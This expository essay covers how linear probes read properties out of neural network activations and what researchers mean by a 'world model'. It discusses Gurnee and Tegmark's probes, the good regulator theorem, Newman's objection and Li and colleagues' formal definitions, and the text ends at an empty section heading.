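# What counts as a world model, and what linear decodability can establish

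## What does a linear probe measure?

A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to the internal activity of an already trained neural network to predict some fact about the network's input. The fact might be a city's latitude when the input is the city's name, or which piece stands on a given square when the input is a list of moves in a board game. Probes often predict well, even for language models that have only processed text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted probes to the Llama-2 family of language models and recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of places around the world from the models' activity when given only the places' names.

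Findings like these are part of a long-running argument about what language models learn. Some researchers think the models learn only an enormous collection of surface statistics. Others think they develop a "world model", an internal picture of the things the text is about, and cite probe results as evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on what "world model" means, and researchers use the term for at least three things: a model that predicts how a situation unfolds, one whose structure matches the world's, and one that captures what causes what. The measurement is the same for all three, so this section describes it first.

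### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters over a vast body of text so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. During this training, called next-token prediction, nobody labels cities with their coordinates.

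Most current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design as a stack of layers that communicate through one shared channel. The model first replaces each token with a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Every layer then computes further vectors at each token position and adds them to the total so far. Two kinds of component do this work: attention, which moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small nonlinear network that processes each position separately. The running total is the residual stream. If $h_0$ is the starting vector at some position, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

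$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where the terms in the bracket are whatever layer $k$ added. After the last layer, a linear map turns the total into scores for the next token. The numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input are its activations. In the Llama-2 models, one residual-stream vector contains between 4,096 and 8,192 of them.

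Elhage and colleagues point out that each layer takes its input from the residual stream by a linear projection, a set of weighted sums, so anything a weighted sum can pick out is available to a later layer in a single step. They also note that the residual stream has no preferred axes, meaning that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore have no reason to expect a concept to correspond to one particular entry of the vector, so they look for directions, which are fixed combinations of many entries.

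Static word embeddings, which are older than transformers, provide a useful comparison. Each word gets one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in text. The best-known versions are word2vec and GloVe. The static vector for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about a loan or a river, whereas a transformer's activations on "bank" change with the sentence. Static embeddings also have some linear structure. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", although Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe's reported accuracy on such analogies drops from 75% on one test to below 30% on a larger one. According to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, perhaps the earliest probing studies, in 2015, worked on static embeddings, and later studies kept them as a baseline. If a probe does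 just as well on static vectors as on a network's activations, the network's layers have added nothing that the probe can detect.

### Fitting a probe

Gurnee and Tegmark's world map shows the standard procedure. They assembled 39,585 names of places, ran each name through the model, and saved the residual-stream vector at the last token of the name, once for every layer. For any one layer, stacking these vectors gives a matrix $A$ with a row for each place and a column for each entry of the vector. A second matrix, $Y$, holds the labels, here the true latitude and longitude. The probe is a matrix of weights $W$ such that $AW$ comes close to $Y$, and ridge regression finds it:

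$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y.$$

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, and the researcher sets the strength of the penalty with $\lambda$. $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary least squares. The penalty is there because a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit chance patterns in its sample. Fitting changes only $W$, and the language model stays frozen.

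For the same reason, researchers score the probe on examples they held back from the fitting. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, warned that with too many features a probe could fit even random labels, at which point its readings would mean nothing. When the property is a quantity, the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe predicts:

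$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is a true value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. On held-out data the score can be negative, which is worse than guessing the mean. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe scored 0.911 on the world map, using activations 60% of the way through the largest Llama-2 model.

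When the property is a category, such as a part of speech or the occupant of a square, the probe scores each category, and the measure is accuracy, the share of held-out examples it gets right. Accuracy needs a baseline for comparison, because if nine squares in ten are empty, a probe that always answers "empty" is 90% accurate.

A property is linearly decodable from a layer when a linear probe predicts it well on held-out examples. There is no agreed cut-off for "well".

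### A worked example

Suppose a network has only two activations per input, and a researcher fits a probe for latitude on four places. To simplify the arithmetic, the researcher labels each place with its latitude minus the average of the four, in tens of degrees.

| Place | Activations | True label | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | 4 | 2.8 |
| Q | (1, −1) | 1 | 1.2 |
| R | (−1, 1) | −2 | −1.2 |
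| S | (−1, −1) | −3 | −2.8 |

For these points, $A^\top A$ is 4 times the identity matrix and $A^\top Y$ is (10, 4). With $\lambda = 1$, the ridge formula divides (10, 4) by 4 + 1, which gives the weights (2, 0.8). The probe therefore predicts twice the first activation plus 0.8 times the second, as shown in the last column. With no penalty, the weights would be (2.5, 1) and would fit these four points slightly better, with an R² of 0.97 instead of 0.93.

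A probe should be judged by its score on places it wasn't trained on. Suppose one such place has activations (2, 0) and a true label of 5, and another has activations (0, −1) and a true label of −1. The probe predicts 4 and −0.8. The squared errors add up to 1.04 and the squared distances from the mean label add up to 18, so R² is 1 − 1.04/18, or about 0.94. If the two true labels were swapped, the same predictions would give an R² of about −2.3.

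The weights (2, 0.8) also define a direction in the plane of activations, and an input's position along that direction determines the prediction. Moving at right angles to it, for instance by (−0.8, 2), doesn't change the prediction, so a probe's score gives no information about what else the activations contain.

### Why the readout is linear

Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes for image classifiers, compared them to thermometers because the probes take a reading at every layer without disturbing the network. They wanted to measure the form of the information more than its amount. Their example is a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly spot the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, a later layer in a network cannot contain more information about the input than the layer it was computed from,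 but it can hold that information in a form that a weighted sum can read more accurately. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error rate at naming the object fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured.

A more powerful probe's accuracy is harder to interpret, because the probe may do the computing itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and an MLP probe 97.3%. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the list. The MLP probe still scored 92.8%, against 71.2% for the linear one. Memorisation could therefore account for nearly all of the MLP probe's success on parts of speech. This concern is weaker for the linear probe, but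 memorisation could still account for much of its accuracy.

Some researchers have argued instead for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold, as Belinkov's review describes. That seems right for measuring the amount of information, but this usually isn't the question, because the raw text already contains whatever the network computes from it. Another argument for linear probes is that a linear readout resembles what the network's next layer can do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this as a decent heuristic, but notes that neuroscientists have criticised linear mappings both as too permissive and as too restrictive. In practice, a more complex probe can be used to check a simpler one. Gurnee and Tegmark's MLP probe scored 0.926 and their linear probe 0.911, and they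 took the small gap as a sign that there was little geographic information that only a nonlinear probe could decode.

### Decodable, represented, used

A high held-out score shows that a property is linearly decodable. Papers often go from this to the stronger claim that the property is linearly represented, meaning that the network itself encodes it along a direction or flat subspace. Gurnee and Tegmark illustrate the difference with a hypothetical network that has a separate direction for membership of each country but doesn't encode position. A probe could weight each country's direction by that country's latitude, and so place every city at the centre of its country. The probe would score well even though the network represented only countries, because the probe would have learned the geometry from its training labels.

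How much more representation demands is a matter of dispute. At the strict end, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ask that the activations be, for the most part, a linear function of the properties in question:

$$f(x) = Wz(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation vector, $z(x)$ is the vector of properties on a standardised scale, $\mu$ is a constant, and $W$ is a matrix that maps properties to activations, the reverse of a probe. The remainder $\varepsilon$ must be uncorrelated with the properties and have little variance compared with $Wz(x)$. Decodability is a much weaker condition. If the worked example had a third activation that was unrelated to latitude and had a hundred times the variance of either of the others, a probe fitted on enough places would give it almost no weight and score as well as before,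 although latitude would account for only about 1% of the variance in the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports the same pattern in a real network, a speech model tuned to identify speakers. A probe could decode phonetic features from the model's top layers, but those features accounted for a negligible share of the variance there.

The strict standard is probably too strict for a language model, which has to track so many things that no single one could dominate. Looser definitions exist, but they differ. Lee and colleagues' survey describes three that Park and colleagues proposed for a concept such as gender: that the differences between paired words ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change it. Under the probe-based definition, any concept that can be linearly decoded counts as represented.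 Keeping "decodable" and "represented" separate leaves open the question of whether the structure belongs to the network or to the probe.

The last claim is that the network uses the property, meaning that its later computation depends on it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that an internal state can hold information relevant to a system's goals, in an easily decodable format, and still play no part in its behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite similar evidence from human vision. Experimenters could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised what they saw. Some researchers call a representation "causal" if the network uses it. The word describes what happens inside the network, which could use a property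 in this sense without capturing any causes in the outside world.

### Interventions

No probe score can settle whether a network uses a property, because the probe is a bystander. The test is an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations during a run, made to see whether the output changes as expected. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe a common version that removes the probe's direction $w$ from an activation vector $h$:

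$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

In the worked example, place P has activations (1, 1) and the probe's direction is (2, 0.8). The formula changes (1, 1) to roughly (−0.21, 0.52), where the probe predicts zero, the average latitude. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the altered vector. If its answers about P's location get worse but its other answers don't, that is evidence that the network uses the information the probe found. If nothing changes, that is weaker evidence against use, since the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

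Other interventions insert information into the activations. In activation patching, a researcher copies part of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output shifts to match the first input. Gurnee and Tegmark held a single neuron at a series of values while the model completed sentences about when a song, film or book was written, and the predicted decade changed.

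Linear decodability seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to use a piece of information, so a failed probe doesn't rule out use and a successful probe doesn't prove it. In image models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations that gave a probe the right count but had no effect on the model's answer, and others that changed the answer although probes recovered little from them.

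## What do researchers mean by a "world model"?

A network could encode a city's latitude in a linearly decodable form, and use it, without having what most people would call a model of the world. Definitions of "world model" differ on what more the network would need, and the current ones draw on several older ideas.

### Small-scale models

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thinking depends on models. He called the power to predict events one of the most fundamental properties of thought. It lets engineers design a bridge with a margin of safety instead of building one and waiting to see whether it collapses. He defined a model as a physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates (reprinted in the quotation collection *Kenneth Craik*, 2019). An organism that carried in its head a "small-scale model"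 of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and choose the best one before acting.

*The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a thesis that builds on Craik, identifies three ideas in his work: that a model resembles its target in structure, that its main function is prediction, and that the brain is a regulator. Craik saw these ideas as connected. In his view, a model predicts well because its parts are related in the same way as the parts of the world. Later researchers often took up one idea without the others, which is probably partly why "world model" now has several meanings.

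### The regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), they tried to prove that any successful and efficient regulator, including the brain, has to model what it regulates.

In their setup, a system is in some state $S$, a regulator makes a response $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. For a thermostat, $S$ could be the temperature outside, $R$ the heating setting and $Z$ the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy:

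$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k).$$

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become more spread out. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy follows a fixed rule, $R = f(S)$, with one response for each state.

To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one that leads to $z_2$. Moving probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one always lowers entropy. In that state, a regulator that always produced the more likely outcome would therefore do better, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. Choosing at random between responses that lead to the same outcome doesn't raise entropy, but it adds unnecessary complexity, so the simplest regulator always uses the same response.

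This is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a needlessly complex regulator could be just as successful without being a model. A more serious problem is that $f$ can be constant, as *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out. If a room is so well insulated that the weather never affects it, a heater that stays off all year is an optimal regulator, but it would be strange to call that heater a model of the weather. The rule also needn't contain anything about how the system changes over time. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) doubt that the theorem is immediately useful for neural networks, because its premises are unlikely to hold in real settings.

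In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a more general theorem by changing what counts as a model. Under their definition, an outside observer interprets each internal state of an agent as a belief about which states of the environment are possible, and these beliefs have to change consistently as the agent's sensors receive new input. An observer can interpret every good regulator this way, but the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the observer as much as on the agent. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent contains an interesting model for a probe to find.

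### Simulators for agents

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, a world model is usually a separate component. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces this usage to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which paired a controller with a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, made the idea influential in modern deep learning. Their agent had three parts. A vision network (V) compressed each video frame into a short vector $z$. A memory network (M) predicted the next $z$ from the current one, the agent's action and its own internal state $h$. A small controller (C) then chose the action $a$ with a linear function:

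$$a_t = W_c[z_t \; h_t] + b_c.$$

The controller is the same kind of function as a linear probe, except that Ha and Schmidhuber fitted it to earn reward instead of to match labels. In a car-racing game, it averaged 632 points with only $z$ and 906 with both $z$ and $h$, where solving the game requires 900. M's internal state evidently contained information useful for driving that a weighted sum could extract.

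For a second game, in which the agent must dodge fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside M's simulation. In the real game, it then survived about 1,100 time steps on average, well above the 750 required. But the simulation had flaws that the controller could exploit. When Ha and Schmidhuber turned down the randomness in M's predictions, the simulated monsters stopped shooting. A controller trained in that version survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random.

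The term now covers many more systems. Zidan and colleagues' survey includes the Dreamer agents, which learn to act inside a learned simulation, as well as OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google DeepMind's interactive environment generator Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos platform for robotics. Even among these, "world model" has no single meaning. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by a company that builds such systems, distinguishes renderers, which output images for people to view, from simulators, which output a state of the world that other programs can compute with. A renderer may produce a city that looks flawless from above but becomes incoherent when a user tries to drive through it.

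Li and colleagues point out that in model-based reinforcement learning, the designers decide where the model is. Similarly, when developers call a video generator a world model, the name refers to the whole product. Nobody deliberately builds a world model into a language model, so researchers disagree about whether it has one. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) set video generators aside, arguing that producing plausible video is different from having internal representations that track states and the transitions between them.

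### Three families of definition

Definitions of "world model" for language models tend to be informal. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that in machine learning the term often means "internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world". *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", which capture causal structure and yield predictions. *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) defines world models as structure-preserving causal abstractions of things and processes in the world. These definitions mix three requirements that are useful to separate, because a system can meet one and fail the others.

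The first requirement is prediction. A predictive world model tracks the world state, meaning the facts about a situation that matter for what can happen next, and gives correct expectations about what follows. Zidan and colleagues write it as a probability distribution,

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

over the next state $s_{t+1}$, the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and the reward $r_t$, given the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The best reason to expect something similar in a language model is that what a text can sensibly say next depends on the situation it describes. Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, a recorded lecture, gives an example from GPT-3, a model from 2020. In a short story, Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one. GPT-3 continued the story with Janet saying that she would get Jack a top. Later models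 get this right. Andreas suggests that the only really reliable way to write such text may be to infer the state of the story's world, simulate it forward and describe the result. The weakness of a purely predictive definition is that in a small enough world, a list of memorised answers could satisfy it.

A structure-preserving world model has internal states whose relations match the relations among the things modelled. If $m(a)$ is the internal state for a thing $a$, the model preserves a relation $Q$ when some relation $Q'$ among the internal states satisfies

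$$Q(a, b) \iff Q'(m(a), m(b)).$$

For instance, $Q$ could be "lies north of" and $Q'$ could be "has a larger value along this direction". Yildirim and Paul call such a mapping "homomorphic". Their basic example is two systems connected by a linear map, which helps explain why linear probes seem relevant. Li and colleagues build their formal definition on the same idea.

Preserved structure is useful because people can use it to work out facts that nobody stored. The coordinates of the 39,585 places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset take up 79,170 numbers, which are enough to calculate the distance between any two places, about 783 million distances in total. A language model has far too few parameters to memorise its training text, so it has to compress it, and Yildirim and Paul speculate that compression could recover some of the structure behind the text. But a preserved structure can also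 be inert, and Andreas recalls that Gurnee and Tegmark's results set off an online debate about whether a map is really a model at all.

A causal world model represents what causes what, so it gives right answers about changes and counterfactuals. Some researchers require this because correlations can predict well until somebody changes something. Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions and was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training data. The ruler is a useful clue in photographs from the same collection, but removing it doesn't make a lesion benign. Yildirim and Paul found a similar weakness in GPT-4 in 2023. They asked it whether it is easier to balance a ball on top of a box or a box on top of a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on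 the box ten times out of ten. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. A model of the forces involved would give the same answer to both questions.

Li and colleagues consider the causal requirement very strong and think much weaker kinds of model are interesting too. That seems reasonable, as long as nobody takes evidence for a weaker kind as evidence for the causal kind.

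### Maps, orreries and simulators

Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree. He ranks models by which questions people can answer with them and how much work is left to the user. In his solar system example, a printed map shows how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, along with many other facts that nobody had to write down separately. But the map is static, so it can't show where the planets will be in three weeks.

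An orrery, a mechanical model with planets on rotating arms, can predict when the next eclipse will happen. The user sets it to today's positions and turns a crank until the eclipse appears. But the builder has fixed the orbits in metal, so to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, someone would have to work out the new orbits and rebuild the machine. A computer simulation that calculates the gravitational pull of every body on every other can predict the effects of the swap as well, but it needs much more computation and takes more work to set up.

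Andreas placed the language models of 2024 somewhere between maps and orreries, and thought they might be starting to move higher on this scale when they had tools or could write out intermediate steps. Mitchell, summarising this scheme, classes the geography in static word embeddings as map-like and the tracking of who does what in a story as closer to an orrery. She adds that maps and orreries are useful only to someone who can read them. Researchers still have a poor understanding of what does this reading inside a brain or a network.

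The map corresponds roughly to preserved structure, the orrery to prediction, and the simulation to causes. For the solar system, these can be ranked in that order, because anyone who can simulate the planets can also draw the map. The same order doesn't have to hold for other systems.

### Cities, routes and traffic

Suppose a region has three pieces of software: a table of city coordinates, a route planner and a traffic simulator.

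The table lists each city's latitude and longitude. Distances between its entries match distances between the cities, so it preserves the geography, but it has no information about what happens next.

The route planner gives every junction an arbitrary number. For each junction and each possible turn, it stores the junction the driver will reach and the usual travel time. It tracks where the driver is and correctly predicts what comes next, but it has no coordinates and can't work out which of two cities is farther north. It does preserve which junctions are a single turn apart, so a claim that a model preserves structure has to specify which structure. A planner that learns from examples may not preserve even which junctions are connected. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* (2024) describes a model that gave nearly perfect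 driving directions in New York City without an accurate internal map. Quanta Magazine reports that the model's performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets.

Now suppose that 2,000 cars an hour cross a river, half by a bridge and half by a tunnel, and that each crossing takes

$$t = 10 + \frac{n}{100}$$

minutes when $n$ cars an hour use it. Both crossings take 20 minutes, and the planner's records agree. Then the city closes the bridge. The planner can delete the bridge and send drivers to the tunnel, but it still predicts 20 minutes, because its records come from days when the bridge was open. With all 2,000 cars in the tunnel, the crossing takes 30 minutes. The traffic simulator gets this right because it calculates travel time from the number of cars.

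The simulator needs the roads' lengths and capacities but not the cities' coordinates. It can also be less accurate than the planner on an ordinary morning. If its operator enters 800 cars for each crossing instead of 1,000, it predicts an 18-minute journey, though it still correctly predicts how extra cars affect the journey.

| | Preserves the cities' geography | Predicts an ordinary journey | Predicts the effect of closing the bridge |
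|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate table | Yes | No | No |
| Route planner | No | Yes | No |
| Traffic simulator | No | Only with accurate traffic counts | Yes |

A linear probe would recover latitude and longitude perfectly from the table, but it would fail on the planner and the simulator, the two systems we can use to answer questions about a journey.

### Two meanings of "causal"

The word "causal" is especially confusing because researchers use it to describe both what a representation is about and what it does. When Yildirim and Paul define world models as causal, they mean that the representations capture processes in the real world, such as how objects move when something pushes them. Later in the same paper, they use "causally" for an effect inside a network, describing an experiment on a network trained on the board game Othello in which changing its internal record of the board affected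 the moves it predicted.

It is clearer to call something a "used representation" if it has effects inside the network, and a "causal world model" if it captures causes outside it. Either can exist without the other. A program that calculates distances from the coordinate table uses the table, since changing a city's latitude there changes the program's answers, but the table contains nothing about causes. The traffic simulator captures causes, but if a company installs it and never connects it to the software that directs drivers, it has no effect on the directions they get.

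## When does a structure inside a network count as a model of something outside it?

The structure-preserving definition of a world model requires relations inside the network to match relations in the world. On its own, this requirement excludes almost nothing. Computer scientists have tried to fix the definition by restricting how an observer may read the model out of the network, while philosophers have added the requirement that the network use the match.

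### Matching structures are cheap

Suppose a program stores four cities as arbitrary numbers: Oslo is 7, Berlin is 2, Rome is 9 and Cairo is 4. Larger numbers don't go with more northerly cities, since that rule gets only three of the six pairs right. But take the relation that holds between the following pairs of numbers, in this order, and between no others:

$$(7,2),\ (7,9),\ (7,4),\ (2,9),\ (2,4),\ (9,4).$$

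In each pair, the first number represents a city that lies north of the city represented by the second, and the list contains every such pair. The program therefore preserves the relation "lies north of", because the definition in the previous section required only that *some* relation among the internal states match it. By the same reasoning, the program preserves every other relation between the cities. Four states form 16 ordered pairs, so there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible relations among them. One matches "has more inhabitants than", and another matches "has better restaurants than".

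In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Newman (1928) raised this problem against Bertrand Russell's claim that we can know only the structure of the external world. Newman accepted Russell's account of shared structure. For example, if somebody draws a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though a line is nothing like an acquaintance. But Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure.

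Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, sets out the proof. Take a relation $R$ on a set $U$, and a second set $V$ that is at least as large. Pair each member $a$ of $U$ with a different member $r(a)$ of $V$, in any way at all, and define

$$R' = \{(r(a), r(b)) : (a,b) \in R\}.$$

By construction, $R'$ holds between two members of $V$ exactly when $R$ holds between their partners in $U$. If we know only that some relation gives a collection a certain structure, we have learned only roughly how many members the collection has.

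Newman doubted that banning artificial relations, such as the list of number pairs above, would work, because people can usually find a respectable description for such a relation. He imagined four events named a, α, β and γ, and a relation that links a to each of the other three. The relation looks like a bare list, but "denoted by letters of different alphabets" describes it. He concluded that a claim about structure is informative only if it is about the structure that a definite, already specified relation produces.

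Russell conceded the point in a letter, according to Votsis. Votsis himself thinks the charge of triviality goes too far. Anyone can work out by arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but a person who counts two heaps of objects and gets 256 has still learned something about the heaps. That seems right for structures that researchers discover by measurement. Votsis agrees, though, that merely saying a suitable relation exists is uninformative.

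A researcher who claims to have found a model inside a network therefore has to specify which internal relation matches the external one. For a linear probe, the internal relation is "has a larger weighted sum", with the weights fixed before the test on held-out examples. If a fifth city has the internal number 5, the rule "larger means farther north" makes a prediction about its location that could be wrong, while the list of pairs makes no prediction.

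### A definition built on simple readouts

Li and colleagues define this idea formally. Their main example is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues reported in 2017. Radford's team trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The value of one neuron nonetheless predicted whether a review was favourable as well as the best systems of the time.

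| Symbol | What it stands for | In the sentiment example |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | The world | The reviewers and their feelings, and everything else behind the reviews |
| $\alpha$ | The observation function, which turns the world into data | People writing the reviews and researchers collecting them |
| $X$ | The network's input | The text of a review |
| $f_1$ | The first part of the network's computation | The steps from the text to the neurons |
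| $Z$ | Activations | The values of all the neurons |
| $f_2$ | The rest of the computation | The steps from the neurons to a prediction |
| $Y$ | The output | The next character |
| $M$ | The candidate world model | The writer's sentiment |
| $\varphi_1$ | A simple description of the world | A person's judgment of the writer's sentiment |
| $g$ | A simple readout | The value of the one neuron |

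The activations contain a world model if, for every state $w$ of the world,

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w).$$

The equation holds when two routes from the world to the model give the same result. On the right-hand side, a person judges directly how the reviewer felt. On the left, the reviewer writes a text, the network processes it, and the researcher looks at a neuron. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, and Li and colleagues accept this. They add that a network with an approximate match may be combining a world model with cruder rules of thumb.

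The definition requires $g$ and $\varphi_1$ to be simple because it would otherwise be empty. Without this requirement, a researcher could apply any function $g$ to any network and call the output the model, which is Newman's problem again. So the researcher has to choose in advance which functions count as simple. For the sentiment neuron, these are readouts of a single neuron. The class could also consist of small MLPs.

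Linearity is one choice of what counts as simple in this definition. With that choice and a threshold for accuracy, the equation means that the description is linearly decodable. Whether a network has a world model under this definition therefore depends on the class of readouts allowed, and a network that fails with linear readouts may pass with MLPs.

Simplicity is harder to define for $\varphi_1$ because nobody has a mathematical description of reviewers and their moods. Li and colleagues suggest allowing descriptions that people can understand, a criterion they admit is vague. In practice, this often means labels that people can assign.

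### Why a lookup table fails

The definition concerns a network's internal states, so perfect behaviour isn't enough to satisfy it. Li and colleagues give the example of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which has fewer than a million possible sequences of moves. A program could store every sequence in a table along with the resulting board. It would never make a mistake, but Li and colleagues think it would be unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

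How the table fails depends on how the program is built. Suppose the program's only internal state is the number of the matching row, and the rows are in random order. No linear function of the row number gives the contents of a square. Any function that recovered the board would need to contain the table, so it wouldn't be simple.

Suppose instead that the program has a separate activation for each row, which is 1 when that row matches and 0 otherwise. A linear readout can then recover the board perfectly, because its weights can store a copy of the table, one row per activation. Requiring the readout to be linear therefore doesn't exclude this program, but testing on held-out examples does, because a probe can't learn the right weights for a row that was absent from its training data. Li and colleagues warn that linear maps become fairly powerful when there are many activations.

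### Conditions that exclude other trivial cases

A network could satisfy the basic equation for several other uninteresting reasons, and Li and colleagues add a condition for each.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function $h$ can compute it directly from the input, so that $h(x) = g(f_1(x))$. This excludes cases in which the data already contain the model and the network only passes it on. For example, suppose a network receives a pendulum's position at regular intervals and learns to predict the next reading. A probe might show that its activations encode the pendulum's full state, both position and speed. But a theorem by Floris Takens implies that, under mild conditions, five successive readings already contain a smoothly distorted copy of that two-number state, so the network may have only stored the last five readings.

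Word statistics raise the same concern for language models. Vector arithmetic on static word embeddings also works for capitals. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" gives "Rome". Li and colleagues point out that even simple counts of which words occur together have some of this linear structure. If a network's input consists of such counts, a researcher who finds capitals or social categories in its activations may only be finding what was already in the data.

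The sentiment neuron passes this test easily if the rival readouts can use only one character of the review, since no single character shows whether the writer was happy. That version of the test seems too easy, because a weighted count of words such as "excellent" and "refund" would predict sentiment fairly well, and it is also a linear function of the input if the text is represented as word counts. So whether the neuron counts as learned depends heavily on which functions of the input a researcher treats as simple. When the input and the activations differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the first part of the network with a random function and checking whether a readout still succeeds.

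A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output. If Radford's team had trained the network to label reviews as positive or negative, finding sentiment in the layers just before the label would be unsurprising. But the network produced single characters, and you can tell very little about a review's tone from its next character. Many researchers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

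A model that is both learned and emergent can still be idle, like any decodable property that the network doesn't use. To exclude such cases, Li and colleagues require a *causal* world model to predict some aspect of the output. In symbols, there must be an aspect $A$ of the output, a function $h$ that picks it out and a function $\varphi_2$ from the model to $A$ such that

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z)).$$

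Here $z$ is the network's activations. The aspect also has to vary, because anything can "predict" a constant. For the sentiment neuron, $A$ is the tone of the network's text, as judged by human readers. The network wrote negative text when Radford's team held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. Li and colleagues mention a later paper that questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but they consider its results unclear.

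A structure that meets this condition is a representation the network uses, but it isn't necessarily a causal world model in the earlier sense. For example, the sentiment neuron could pass every test here without containing any information about why reviewers get annoyed.

A *causally complete* world model determines the entire output, so that $\varphi_2(g(z)) = f_2(z)$. The sentiment neuron isn't causally complete, since a positive review can continue with almost any letter. Li and colleagues don't expect anyone to find a complete model inside a system like ChatGPT, but they think one may exist in small networks that do arithmetic. Completeness is best seen as an ideal, which would let a researcher explain everything the network does in terms of the model.

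A *local* world model satisfies the equations only for some part of the world. A language model tuned on short descriptions of a few objects might keep track of those objects but do nothing similar for other kinds of text. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. The word "local" mainly guards against overstatement, since evidence that a neuron tracks sentiment in Amazon reviews isn't evidence that it tracks sentiment in diaries or diplomatic letters.

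### Making use of the match

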